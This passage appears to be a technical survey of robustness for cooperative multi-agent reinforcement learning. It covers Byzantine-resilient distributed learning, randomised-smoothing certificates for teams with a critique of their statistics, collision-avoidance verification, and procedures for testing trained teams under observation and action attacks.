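In distributed learning, no central computer collects the agents' data. Each agent sees the state and the joint action but only its own cost, and the team wants to minimise the average cost. The agents therefore exchange estimates of the Q function with their neighbours in a communication graph, whose links show who can talk to whom. In a standard method called QD-learning, agent i updates its estimate for the current state and action by

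Qᵢ ← Qᵢ − β Σ ( Qᵢ − Qⱼ ) + α( cᵢ + γ min Qᵢ′ − Qᵢ )

The sum runs over neighbours j and pulls agent i's estimate towards theirs. The last term is an ordinary Q-learning update, where cᵢ is agent i's own cost and min Qᵢ′ is its lowest estimate for the next state. Without false messages, all the agents' estimates converge to the optimal values for the average cost.

One false estimate can badly distort an average. If an agent averages the values 4, 5, 5, 6 and 100, it gets 24. A common defence is trimming, or dropping the F highest and F lowest values before averaging. With F = 1, the agent drops 4 and 100, and the mean of the rest is 5.3. If at most F values are false, any false values that remain lie within the range of the true ones.

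Trimming still leaves an error. If the 100 is false, the true values average 5, but the trimmed mean is 5.3. An attacker who sends 4 instead of 100 would lower the trimmed mean to 4.7 and can repeat this in every round.

The 100 may also be true. If one agent has a very high cost that no other agent can see, the correct average is 24 and trimming removes the most important information. The other agents receive the same five numbers whether the 100 is true or false, so no rule can give the right answer in both cases. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) cites earlier work showing that learners generally cannot find the exact optimal values when agents themselves may lie.

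Trimming can cause errors even when it removes every false value, because an agent may keep its neighbour's estimate while the neighbour drops the agent's. For example, if two agents hold 0 and 10 and move towards each other at the same rate, both reach the true average of 5. If the second drops the first's estimate, only the first moves, and both end at 10.

### Why the communication graph needs redundancy

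Trimming can also block information from passing between parts of a team. Suppose ten agents form two groups of five, and each agent exchanges messages with everyone in its own group and one agent in the other. One group starts with the estimate 0 and the other with 10. With F = 1, each agent in the first group receives four 0s and one 10, and drops the 10. Each agent in the second group likewise drops the single 0 it receives. If the agents update only by trimmed averaging, the groups never agree, even though no agent sends a false message.

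Methods that trim therefore often require the graph to be (2F + 1)-robust. This means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with 2F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group, so some outside information survives the trimming. The two groups of five fail this test for F = 1 because each agent has only one neighbour outside its group, and at least one agent would need three. Checking the condition is coNP-complete, so no efficient method is known for large graphs in general.

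### Exact learning over unreliable links

Lee and Panagou avoid trimming by assuming that all agents are honest and only the links between them can fail. In each round of communication, an attacker may alter or block messages on up to F links. The agents check each estimate by comparing copies that arrive by different routes:

1. Each agent sends its current estimate, labelled with its own number, to its neighbours.
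2. Each agent passes on the estimates it received.
3. An agent accepts an estimate only if it has at least 3F + 1 identical copies.
4. It then makes the QD-learning update with the accepted estimates.

With F = 1, an attacked link can give false values to the agents at both of its ends in the first round, and each may pass its false value on. Another attacked link in the second round can add a third false copy, so an agent needs four copies of a value to be safe. To be sure of four true copies, it needs 4 + 3 = 7 routes to the sender, each either a direct link or a path through one shared neighbour. In general, it needs 6F + 1 routes.

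The graph must also ensure that if one agent accepts another's estimates, the other accepts its estimates in return. Lee and Panagou call this property (6F + 1, 0)-redundancy. Every two agents must have either at least 6F + 1 such routes between them or none, and the pairs with enough routes must connect the whole team. A designer can check this in time proportional to at most the cube of the number of agents. The property requires many links. The ten-agent graph in their test has 42 of the 45 possible links, to tolerate one attacked link per round.

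Lee and Panagou prove that every agent's estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1 under this condition and the usual assumptions of tabular Q-learning.

In their simulation, ten robots had to complete six tasks in order, and the team chose a pair for each task. The attacker replaced values on one random link per round with 10,000. The new method chose the same pairs as learning without an attack, while a trimming method chose a different pair for four of the six tasks. Trimming easily removes values as extreme as 10,000, so its errors probably come from dropped true estimates and one-sided exchanges. Smaller false values would test trimming harder.

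### From tables to actor-critic learning

A table of Q values becomes too large for most realistic tasks, so Lee and Panagou (2026) extend the method to actor-critic learning in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The agents now exchange the weights of their critics and of their models of the team's average reward. For each sender, an agent takes the version it received most often and accepts it if it received at least r − F copies, where r is the number of routes the designer requires.

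The graph must now be (r, r − 2F − 1)-redundant with r greater than 2F. With F = 1 and r = 3, two agents have either three or more routes between them or none, and two matching copies are enough. The requirement is lower partly because the attacker is weaker, as F now limits the total number of attacks across both rounds of a step. For ten agents, the same construction takes 24 links instead of 42.

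Lee and Panagou prove that, for any fixed joint policy, the critics and reward models converge to the same weights as they would without an attack. The policies then converge to stable points of the attack-free learning process, which may be only locally good, as is usual in actor-critic learning. The proof requires that the critics and reward models be linear functions of fixed features.

The test used small neural networks, which the proof does not cover. Ten agents had to form a circle around a landmark. One or two of their links were attacked, and the communication graph changed every 20 episodes. The attacker shifted the weights by an amount that depended on their average size, which is subtler than sending 10,000. Over five random seeds, the method reached the same reward as training without an attack. A method based on trimming and another that adds a projection step both ended with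 lower rewards.

Despite the titles of the two papers, their guarantees do not cover Byzantine agents in the sense used for teams. If an agent lies about its own estimate, honest neighbours pass the lie on and all the copies agree, so comparing them can confirm what the agent sent but not whether it is true. If agents can sign their messages, as in the generals' problem, a single copy is enough to detect an alteration, although an attacker can still block messages. A designer concerned about hijacked partners needs either to use a method such as trimming and accept some error, or to ensure that honest agents can check one another's estimates.

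### When all agents face the same choice

Honest agents can check one another in a multi-armed bandit, the simplest reinforcement learning problem. It has one state, and in each round an agent picks one of several options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. If all agents face the same arms, honest estimates of these rewards differ only by chance, and the differences shrink as the agents collect data. An estimate that stays far from the others is very likely to be false, so trimming can work much better here than with private costs.

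In DeMABAR, an algorithm from *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2026), agents try the arms for a period, send their results to their neighbours, trim the reported averages for each arm and use the rest to plan the next period. They never rule out an arm completely, so they can recover from a misleading period. The algorithm assumes that at most a known share α of each honest agent's neighbours is Byzantine, where α is below one half.

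Hu and colleagues measure regret, the expected reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best arm. Let Δₖ be the gap between the average rewards of the best arm and arm k, and Δ the smallest gap above 0. For V agents, K arms and T rounds, the regret of an honest agent i grows at most in proportion to

[ ln(VT) / (1 − 2α) ] × [ Σ ln(VT) / (vᵢΔₖ) + K ln(1/Δ) / (v_min Δ) ]

The sum runs over all arms worse than the best. A neighbourhood consists of an agent and its neighbours. The size of the smallest neighbourhood in the graph is v_min, and vᵢ is the size of the smallest among those of agent i and its neighbours. More neighbours reduce the bound, while more Byzantine ones raise it through the factor 1/(1 − 2α), which is 2 at α = 0.25 and 5 at α = 0.4. The number of messages grows only logarithmically with T because the agents communicate once per period.

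An agent that learns alone can achieve regret proportional to Σ ln(T)/Δₖ, with one logarithm instead of two. For 100 agents, 50,000 rounds and α = 0.25, the first part of DeMABAR's bound is lower than the lone agent's regret only if vᵢ is at least 44, ignoring constant factors. DeMABAR's bound is also higher than the lowest regret any algorithm could achieve, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether this gap can be closed.

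Hu and colleagues' experiment also raises doubts about the benefit of cooperation in small teams. Two agents were Byzantine, and each honest agent had at most one Byzantine neighbour. DeMABAR beat an earlier Byzantine-resilient method, but agents that used a good single-agent algorithm and never communicated did about as well. Hu and colleagues expect cooperation to help more in larger networks. Lee and Panagou's method depends on agents relaying reports, but Hu and colleagues let agents use only reports from direct neighbours when some agents are Byzantine, because a Byzantine neighbour could alter anything it passes on.

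## Certifying actions and team reward under bounded observation error

AME protects an agent from false messages by voting over subsets of the messages it receives. Randomised smoothing similarly votes over many noisy copies of the agent's own observation. The resulting certificate covers every change to the observation up to a certain size. A team needs such a certificate for each agent at each step, and combining these certificates into a guarantee about reward is difficult.

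### Randomised smoothing

A designer can turn any trained policy with discrete actions into a smoothed policy:

1. Make many copies of the observation and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry.
2. Run the policy on each copy, count the actions and take the most common one.
3. From the counts, compute a lower bound p_A on the probability of the leading action under noise, and an upper bound p_B on the probability of the runner-up.
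4. Compute the certified radius:

R = (σ/2)( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. The smoothed policy keeps its action under any change of less than R in ℓ₂ norm to the observation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this for image classifiers in 2019. With σ = 0.1 and frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.128.

The formula comes from a worst case. If an attacker shifts the observation by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies also moves by d. The leading action loses the most votes when the policy's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. Its probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), and the runner-up's can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). These two probabilities are equal when d = R.

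For a policy with one flat boundary, R is exactly the distance to it. Suppose an agent picks A whenever its reading is above 0.5, and the true reading is 0.55. It picks A on 69% of the noisy copies when σ = 0.1 and on 60% when σ = 0.2, but R is 0.05 in both cases. For a more complicated policy, more noise averages out small regions where the action changes, which can increase the radius but also reduce the reward.

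The number of copies also limits the radius. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies produce the leading action, the lower bound on that action's probability at 99% confidence is about 0.893, and R falls from 0.128 to 0.124. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the bound is 0.9995, so R cannot exceed about 3.3σ.

### What smoothing costs

A smoothed agent has to act well on noisy observations, and the noise is usually much larger than the observation error the agent is certified against. For an observation with n entries, the noise has a typical length of σ√n. Observations in Ahmed's path-finding task have 75 entries, so at σ = 0.1 the typical length is about 0.87, while the average certified radius of his best policy is 0.141.

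Smoothing reduced clean success to about 65% for all of Ahmed's policies, although ordinary PPO reached 95.8% without it. He therefore deploys the unsmoothed policies, which the certificate does not cover, and uses the radius only to compare how smooth they are. Adversarial training raised the average radius from 0.088 to 0.139, but fine-tuning with the MACER loss, which is meant to increase it, added only 0.002. With 500 copies per estimate, no radius could exceed about 0.22. The smoothed version of Adv-PPO averaged 0.207, so it nearly always kept its action under noise.

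Training for the smoothing noise can recover some of the lost reward. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, found that earlier smoothed single agents earned much less clean reward than unsmoothed ones and were barely more robust. Their S-DQN agent first passes each noisy observation through a denoising network. They also showed that ordinary PGD, which ignores the smoothing noise, is a weak test of smoothed agents. It reduced S-DQN's reward by an average of 23.6% over three Atari games, while a version that includes the noise in its search reduced it by 61.8%.

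### Adversaries that react during an episode

Requiring a fixed radius at every step is strict, because if the action can change at even one step, the agent may reach uncertified states and the guarantee on total reward is lost. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) certifies the total reward of a single agent directly, so individual actions may change. The agent adds one random draw of noise to each observation and acts on the result, without taking a vote.

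The proof for image classifiers does not cover this agent, because an adversary can react to the agent's actions. Suppose the agent's first action reveals whether the noise pushed its first reading up or down. The adversary can then shift the second reading up in one case and down in the other. The proof requires that the attack move the whole noise distribution by a fixed amount, but this adversary moves different parts of it in different directions.

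Kumar and colleagues solve this by reducing any such adversary to one that does not react:

1. Replace an adversary that makes random choices with a deterministic one that does at least as much harm.
2. Let it spend all of its remaining budget at the last step, which can only make the worst case worse.
3. Combine its last two shifts into a single shift of the same total length, in the first entry of the earlier observation. With Gaussian noise, the worst-case probability depends on the length of the shifts and not on their direction.
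4. Repeat step 3 until the whole budget is in the first entry of the first observation. This adversary has nothing to react to, so the usual calculation applies.

The budget B is the ℓ₂ norm of all the changes in an episode taken together, and the adversary can divide it among the steps as it likes. If the noisy agent reaches some total reward with probability p when there is no attack, it still does so under attack with probability at least

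Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

For p = 0.9 and B = σ, the bound is 0.61. It also gives a minimum for the expected reward. Suppose an agent always earns 0, 5 or 10, and earns at least 5 in 99% of noisy episodes and 10 in 90%. Its average reward without an attack is 9.45. At B = σ, the two probabilities are at least 0.908 and 0.611, so the expected reward is at least 5 × 0.908 + 5 × 0.611 ≈ 7.6. In practice, the tester estimates the probabilities from sample episodes and subtracts a margin for sampling error.

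Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games and two simple control tasks, computing each certificate from 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence. In the balancing task Cartpole and in a version of Pong that ends after one goal, the smoothed agents' guaranteed reward was higher than the reward ordinary agents earned under attack.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side scores 21 goals. The theorem allows for tasks in which one early error ruins everything that follows, and no better bound is possible without assumptions about the task. But in Pong, an error in one round has little effect on the next. The budget needed to disrupt every round grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the noise the agent can tolerate does not grow. Long team tasks with loosely connected parts, such as traffic control, would have the same problem.

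Later single-agent work refines this approach. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes the lower bound on average reward directly by optimisation, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents to have larger certified radii.

### A radius for each agent and for the team

*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) presented the first certificate for cooperative teams. It applies to teams trained with VDN or QMIX and covers an adversary who changes every agent's observation at every step. Each agent chooses its action by vote, taking the one its policy selects most often when noise is added to its observations.

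Treating the joint action as a single choice and counting how often each combination occurs is the simplest approach, but it loses much of the agents' individual robustness. Suppose four agents each have two actions, and each agent chooses its leading action on 90% of noisy copies of its observation. The leading joint action has a probability of 0.66, and the runner-up has 0.07. At σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.093, which limits the combined length of the changes to all four agents' observations. If the changes are equal, each can be at most 0.046.

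Mu and colleagues instead compute a radius dᵢ for each agent from its own counts, which gives 0.128 for each of these four agents. The team's radius in that state is the smallest:

D = min(d₁, …, dₙ)

D is the smallest of the agents' certified radii. If no agent's observation changes by more than D, no agent changes its action. One uncertain agent can make D very small. For example, if three agents each choose between two actions, and their leading actions have frequencies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the radii are 0.128, 0.084 and 0.025, so D is 0.025.

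Counting actions also gives larger radii than CROP, an earlier single-agent method that averages Q values over the noisy copies. CROP's radius depends on the gap between the top two actions' averages relative to the network's full output range. If outputs can range from −10 to 10 and the two best actions average 5.2 and 5.0, the radius at σ = 0.1 is only 0.0016, and allowing for sampling error reduces it to zero, even with 10,000 copies. If the same action ranks first on 90% of those copies, counting gives a radius of 0.124 after allowing for sampling error.

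### Searching for the lowest team reward

When some decisions are too uncertain to certify, Mu and colleagues use a tree search to look for the lowest reward the team could get:

1. Start from an initial state and smooth every agent's policy.
2. If an agent's leading action clearly has a majority, keep only that action. Otherwise, keep the runner-up as well.
3. Simulate every combination of the remaining actions, and repeat from the states they lead to.
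4. Report the lowest total reward over all paths and the smallest radius found along the way.

To save time, the search abandons a path once its reward exceeds the lowest total found so far. This is safe only if later rewards cannot be negative.

The main experiments used 10,000 noise samples and α = 0.01, the permitted probability of error in each test. The tasks were Checkers, with two agents, and Switch, with four. The table lists the results for σ = 0.03, 0.06 and 0.1, in that order.

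| Team | Certified radius | Certified reward | Reward under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, Checkers | 0.0117, 0.0221, 0.0309 | 79.84 at each σ | 79.84 at each σ |
| QMIX, Checkers | 0.0144, 0.0369, 0.0384 | 19.96 at each σ | 19.96 at each σ |
| VDN, Switch | 0.0147, 0.284 (as printed), 0.036 | 19.4, 14.4, 14 | 19.4, 19.4, 14.4 |
| QMIX, Switch | 0.0173, 0.0233, 0.038 | −20 at each σ | −20 at each σ |

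The printed radius of 0.284 is almost certainly a misprint. At σ = 0.06 and α = 0.01, 10,000 samples cannot certify a radius above about 0.2, even if they all agree. Certifying 0.284 would take more than four million samples. The intended value may be 0.0284, which would fit between the neighbouring values.

A team with a larger radius can still earn less reward. On Switch at σ = 0.1, QMIX has a slightly larger radius than VDN, but its certified reward is −20, compared with 14 for VDN. The QMIX team has failed to learn the task, and its certificate guarantees that small changes to the observations will not alter its behaviour. On Checkers, QMIX again has the larger radius but earns a quarter of VDN's reward. A policy that ignores its observations, like that of the team that always goes Left, would have the largest radius.

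Individual radii can be misleading for the same reason. In the Checkers team trained with VDN, one agent always had a much larger radius than the other. Mu and colleagues suggest that VDN lets one agent learn a lazy strategy once its partner has learned a useful one.

In ten of the twelve cases, the certified reward equals the reward under PGD. The true worst-case reward cannot be higher than the reward under an actual attack, so if the certificate is valid, it is exact in these cases. But the match does not show that the certificate is valid, because PGD can miss harmful changes.

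### Do the statistics support a team guarantee?

Every radius depends on a confidence bound that can be too high by chance. With four agents and 100 steps, there are 400 bounds. At α = 0.01, up to four of them will be too high on average, and the probability of at least one error can reach 98%. An overestimate for a very stable decision is harmless, because only the smallest radius counts. But the tree search applies α to each test separately, so its result does not hold with 99% confidence for the whole episode.

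A strict correction divides α by the number of tests, which gives 0.01/400 = 0.000025. If VDN's radius of 0.036 on Switch comes from one agent's counts at α = 0.01, the correction reduces it only to about 0.034. Branches in the search tree add more tests. Ten uncertain decisions with two actions each can produce 1,024 paths, or about 410,000 tests, but the radius would still be about 0.032. The stricter threshold also leaves more decisions uncertain, so the search takes longer. Kumar and colleagues use this kind of correction in Cartpole, where they certify each of 200 steps at 99.975% confidence to get 95% overall.

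Mu and colleagues consider the strict correction too conservative, so they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for the radius in a single state. This procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted results that are false. For each agent, they compute a p-value, the probability of seeing a majority this large by chance if the action does not really have one. With four agents and α = 0.01, the procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in order with 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01. It accepts the agent with the last p-value that is within its limit, and all agents before it.

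A guarantee for the whole team has to limit the probability of even one harmful error, so controlling the share of false certificates is not enough. If four of 400 certificates are false, the false share is an acceptable 1%, but an attacker may need only one of them at a decisive step. The procedure also runs separately in each state, so errors still accumulate over the episode.

Before this procedure, Mu and colleagues multiply each agent's p-value by an importance factor. The factor is the Q value of the team's current joint action minus the average Q value over the actions that agent takes under noise, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Suppose an agent's current action gives a Q value of 10, but on half of the noisy copies it chooses another action that gives 9.8. Its factor is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, so a p-value of 0.08 becomes 0.008 and passes a threshold of 0.01. If all rewards were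 ten times as large, the factor would be 1 and the agent would fail, although its behavior would be the same. Valid weighted tests use weights that are fixed in advance and average 1, whereas these factors have no fixed scale, can be 0 or negative, and come from the same noise samples as the p-values.

The factor can also miss agents who can lower the score only by changing their actions together. In the game where the team scores 1 if at least one of two agents chooses the true side, both factors are 0 when both agents choose it, because neither can lower the score by changing alone. An attacker who flips both readings still reduces the score to 0.

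An agent that passes the test without a real majority does limited damage, because its counts usually give a radius near 0, which lowers the minimum. Agents that fail are a more serious problem because the published algorithm removes them before it takes the minimum, so the radius for that state covers only the remaining agents. In the example with radii of 0.128, 0.084 and 0.025, removing the third agent would raise D from 0.025 to 0.084, but an attacker could then change that agent's action with a shift much smaller than 0.084. A higher importance factor makes an agent more likely to fail, so the method tends to remove uncertain agents whose actions matter most, which is the opposite of its stated aim of ignoring agents with little effect.

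The tree search keeps uncertain agents but certifies too large a radius for them. It takes an agent's two leading actions and certifies the distance within which they together have more than half of the votes, but a third action can win with less than half. Suppose the leading actions have 40% of the votes each and a third has 20%. At σ = 0.1, the search certifies a radius of 0.084, but in the worst case a shift of just over 0.041 leaves the first two with slightly less than a third each, and the third action wins.

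The search also simulates each joint action only once, so the lowest reward it finds is a lower bound only if the environment is deterministic, and only for the starting state it searched. The bound may not hold for agents with memory, because each radius covers only a change to the latest observation. Earlier false observations can alter an agent's memory without changing its actions at the time, and then affect a later decision.

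The false-discovery procedure and the importance factors therefore do not support a guarantee for the whole team. Strictly corrected bounds for every agent would support one if the search also used a correct rule for uncertain agents and the environment were deterministic. The Checkers results might change little, since a smallest radius of 0.0309 at σ = 0.1 means that the leading action, or leading pair, had at least 62% of the votes at every decision.

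### One test for the whole team

Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no later certificate of a team's reward under observation error, although one may exist elsewhere. Ahmed certifies only individual actions. The most recent related work, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), certifies a single agent's reward, using a measure that can give extra weight to bad episodes. It reports that cautious training generally improves the guarantee unless the agent becomes too cautious.

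Kumar and colleagues mention teams only as future work, but their theorem already applies to teams. It makes no assumption about how the policy turns noisy observations into actions, so all the agents' observations can form one long vector. Each agent adds its own noise to its part of the vector and acts on that part. The tester runs many noisy episodes, records the team's total reward and applies the same formula. This takes one statistical estimate for the whole team instead of hundreds. The result also holds for random environments and agents with memory.

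The drawback is that all agents and steps share a single budget, B. With σ = 0.1 and B = 0.1, an attacker can change one agent's observation by 0.1 at one step. If it spreads the budget evenly over four agents and 100 steps, each change can be only 0.1/√400 = 0.005. To cover changes of 0.036 to every observation, as VDN's certificate on Switch does, B would have to be 0.72. A team that succeeds in 99% of noisy episodes would then have a guaranteed success rate of less than one in a million. This certificate therefore suits brief attacks at critical moments, while a radius at each step is more useful for small errors that last the whole episode.

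### Certifying that agents do not collide

A designer who mainly needs safety can certify a simpler property than reward. Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024), in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, prove that agents will not collide when their position measurements are wrong by up to a fixed amount. Their method, ReBAR, adds no noise and has no confidence level. For each pair of agents, it works backwards from a collision:

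1. Describe the collision set, which contains all relative positions in which the two agents overlap.
2. Find a region that contains every relative position from which the two policies could cause a collision at the next step, for any permitted measurement error.
3. Check whether this region lies entirely inside the collision set.

If the check passes, agents that are not colliding cannot collide at the next step, so two agents that start apart never collide. If the check fails, the agents can still use the region during operation to test whether their current positions are safe, which takes less than two milliseconds per pair.

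A team is safe if every pair passes. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and each pair took between 200 and 320 seconds to analyse, so analysing the whole team would take at most four hours on one computer. The number of pairs grows only quadratically with the number of agents.

The method needs an exact linear model of how the agents move and networks built from piecewise linear functions. Dong and colleagues tested it on policies trained to imitate existing collision-avoidance rules, not on policies trained by reinforcement learning. The method also guarantees nothing about how well the agents do the task. Robots that never move would pass, and in the corridor, A and B could avoid each other while leaving the landmark at 5 empty.

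## Testing a trained team under noise and attack

Testing a team against attacks gives an upper bound on its worst-case value, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound. The test result is an upper bound because a better attack might reduce the return further. Testing works for any team that can be simulated, but weak attacks give a loose bound.

### One misled unit in StarCraft

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that corrupting one agent's observations was enough to ruin a StarCraft team's performance. They trained a QMIX team of five units to fight five enemies, then let an attacker alter what one unit observed. The attacker first learns, by reinforcement learning, which of that unit's actions would hurt the team most. It then uses a gradient method to change the observation until the unit takes that action.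 PA-AD later divided its attack into the same two steps.

The team stopped winning, and its average reward fell from 20 to 9.4. The misled unit walked away from its allies, hid until the enemy had almost defeated them, and then walked into the enemy's range. The table compares this attack with weaker ones and with direct control of the same unit.

| What the attacker does to one unit | Team's win rate |
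|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.8% |
| Makes it act at random | 3.4% |
| Makes it take the action that its own Q function rates lowest | 1.0% |
| Controls it with a learned policy | 0% |
| Alters its observation with one gradient step | 28.7% |
| Alters its observation with repeated steps towards its lowest-rated action | 7.3% |
| Alters its observation with the full attack | 0% |

A tester who tried only the one-step attack would have concluded that the team still wins more than a quarter of its battles. The full attack reduced the team's reward by 10.62 points and direct control reduced it by 10.65, so a better observation attack could hardly have done more harm.

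Some readings changed substantially. The average ℓ₁ norm of the changes, the sum of their absolute values, was 8.3 over 96 features that each range from −1 to 1. This is about the same as moving four features from one end of their range to the other, so the result provides little evidence about an attacker with a tight ℓ∞ limit. The battle is also easy to lose, since the team loses 97% of the time when just one unit acts at random.

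*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared QMIX and MAPPO on the same map. Without an attack, both teams won every battle. Under the paper's state test, QMIX won 9.38% of battles and MAPPO won 65.62%. The agents' networks have the same structure under both algorithms, so the paper attributes the difference to training. These percentages match 3 and 21 wins in 32 battles. If each team played only 32 battles, MAPPO's true win rate could be from about 48% to 80%, which is still clearly above QMIX's.

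### A test procedure

The tester freezes the policies so the team cannot adapt to the test, and repeats the procedure on several teams that differ only in their training seed.

1. Measure clean performance on a fixed list of starting states and random seeds, and reuse this list in later steps. Measure an untrained team as well.
2. Add random noise within the attack budget.
3. Run a gradient attack such as PGD, with many steps and several random starts.
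4. Train an adversary against the frozen team until the team's return stops falling. Repeat this with several seeds, then run the most harmful adversary on new episodes.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each target (observations, actions and any messages), for different scopes and for budgets from 0 upwards.
6. Stop the attack partway through an episode and measure how well the team recovers.

Reusing the starting states makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, across starting states, returns have a standard deviation of 20 and the harm from an attack has a standard deviation of 5. Over 100 episodes, the standard error of the measured harm is 0.5 if both conditions share their starting states and about 2.9 if they don't.

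The untrained team provides a zero point for the scale. A tester can then report the share of the team's skill that survives an attack:

(attacked return − untrained return) / (clean return − untrained return)

If a team earns 100 on clean observations, 60 under attack and 20 before training, it keeps half of what it learned.

Random noise is a check on the gradient attack. If PGD does no more harm than noise of the same size, PGD has probably failed to find the harmful changes. Harm should also never decrease as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. When the budget is large enough to replace the whole observation, the search is too weak if the team still does better than it would with observations from unrelated episodes.

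An attacker who feeds an agent false observations can do no more harm than one who controls the agent directly, provided the second attacker knows as much as the first. Lin and colleagues' observation attack did nearly as much harm as direct control. When the gap between the two is wide, the policy may be resistant to false observations, or the observation attacker may need more training. The tester should train that attacker for longer before deciding which explanation is right.

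In practice, an attack that requires less knowledge can do as much harm as one that requires more. In 6 of 10 foraging tasks, one of the attacks that Andam and colleagues designed for attackers with limited access did at least as much harm as an attack that imitates the agents' policies, which requires more knowledge. A tester should therefore run several kinds of attack and report the worst result. The score of the most harmful of several adversaries is usually partly due to luck, so step 4 ends with new episodes.

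Varying the scope of the attack quickly increases the number of adversaries to train. A team of ten has 10 single agents and 45 pairs, so testing each at five budgets requires 275 adversaries. The tester can use gradient attacks to find the most vulnerable groups and train adversaries only for those. Testing only single agents is not enough, because the teams that Lee and colleagues trained against one-agent attacks often lost to the coordinated Wolfpack attack.

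In the recovery test, the agents should keep the memories they had when the attack ended, because a test that clears them will miss any mistakes that a false history causes later.

### Thirteen kinds of corruption in 18 tasks

Li, Mao and colleagues ran a large study of this kind, using about 230,000 hours of GPU time. They trained MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO teams on 18 tasks: six with robot hands, six with quadrotors, three in traffic control and three in voltage control for power grids. They varied one training setting at a time, which gave 34 variants, and used five seeds. They evaluated each team 27 times: once under clean conditions, 13 times under corruption and 13 times after it. Their abstract reports 82,620 experiments, which is the product of 5 seeds, 27 evaluations, 18 tasks and 34 variants. Leaving out the 27 evaluations gives 3,060, so most of the experiments are repeated tests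 of the same teams.

The four environments that Li, Mao and colleagues call "real-world" are all simulations. They say the robot simulators are accurate enough for policies to transfer to physical machines. They left out the traffic environment's model of Monaco's road network because its agents have different kinds of observations and actions. The remaining traffic tasks are a synthetic grid of 25 intersections and two tasks in which vehicles follow a leader.

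Twelve of the 13 kinds of corruption affect the observations or actions of either one agent or all agents. The greedy observation attack uses a gradient method to change the agent's action probabilities as much as possible. For the thirteenth kind, Li, Mao and colleagues draw 50 sets of environment parameters, such as obstacle size or electricity demand, and report the worst of the 50 episodes.

They define two measures for a fixed team policy π:

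robustness = E over u of E[ Σ γᵗrₜ ], with corruption u present

resilience = E over u of E[ Σ γᵗrₜ ], without corruption, starting from a state that u led to

Robustness is an average over kinds of corruption, so a team can score well even if it fails completely under one of them. A tester who expects a deliberate attacker should rank teams by their lowest score under any one kind of corruption.

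Resilience, as defined here, partly measures robustness, because a team that withstands the attack well begins its recovery from a better state. To separate the two, a tester could start all the teams from the same set of disturbed states. Li, Mao and colleagues also start a new episode for the recovery test, and their code then clears the memory of recurrent networks. Their default networks have no memory, so this affects only the recurrent variants.

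Two quadrotor examples show why a tester needs both measures. In one task, small adversarial errors in the observations kept two quadrotors from holding their positions at their goals, but they flew there accurately once the errors stopped. In another, the quadrotors coped with extra obstacles but did badly in the recovery test. They started it close to the goal, where one accelerated too hard and overshot, and both then struggled to settle. Training had rarely put them in such a position. (The appendix has the labels for these two cases the wrong way round.)

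### Does clean performance protect a team?

Teams that performed better without corruption were usually also more robust and resilient under mild corruption, but this correlation weakened as the corruption became more severe. The trend was strong across the kinds of corruption, with a coefficient of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. Li, Mao and colleagues conclude that improving cooperation is enough against mild uncertainty, while severe uncertainty requires dedicated methods.

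Part of this pattern follows from defining robustness as the return under corruption rather than the return lost to it. Suppose three teams have returns of 60, 80 and 100 on clean observations. Mild noise that lowers each return by 1 to 5 points cannot change their order, even if the best team loses the most, but a severe attack that lowers returns by 10 to 90 points easily can. The correlation would therefore weaken with severity even if good cooperation gave no protection.

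The finding is still useful to a designer who wants the highest return under slight noise, since the team that performs best without noise will probably provide it. A tester who wants to know whether good cooperation reduces the damage would have to compare what fraction of its noise-free performance each team keeps.

Overall robustness did not differ significantly between the three algorithms, but MADDPG did better when actions were disturbed, and the other two did better when observations were corrupted. Li, Mao and colleagues suggest that MADDPG benefits from the noise it adds to its actions throughout training.

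### Does robustness transfer?

Li, Mao and colleagues also tested, for every pair of kinds of corruption, whether teams that withstand one also withstand the other. They describe observation, action and environment uncertainty as "uncorrelated", and say the same of corruption that affects one agent and corruption that affects all. But their analysis of variance, which checks whether groups have different averages, indicates only that correlations between different kinds are lower than correlations within a kind. The correlations between different kinds could still be well above zero.

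The tests may also overstate the evidence. Thirteen conditions form 78 pairs, but the published degrees of freedom imply 156 correlations (13 × 12), so each pair seems to be counted twice. For the comparison of one agent with all agents, they imply 144 (12 × 12), which suggests that the test also included each condition's correlation with itself, which is always 1. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the test statistics. The difference between observations, actions and environment would remain significant at the 5% level, since its statistic for robustness would fall from 9.53 to about 4.7. The difference between one agent and all agents would no longer be significant, since its statistic would fall from 4.36 to about 2.

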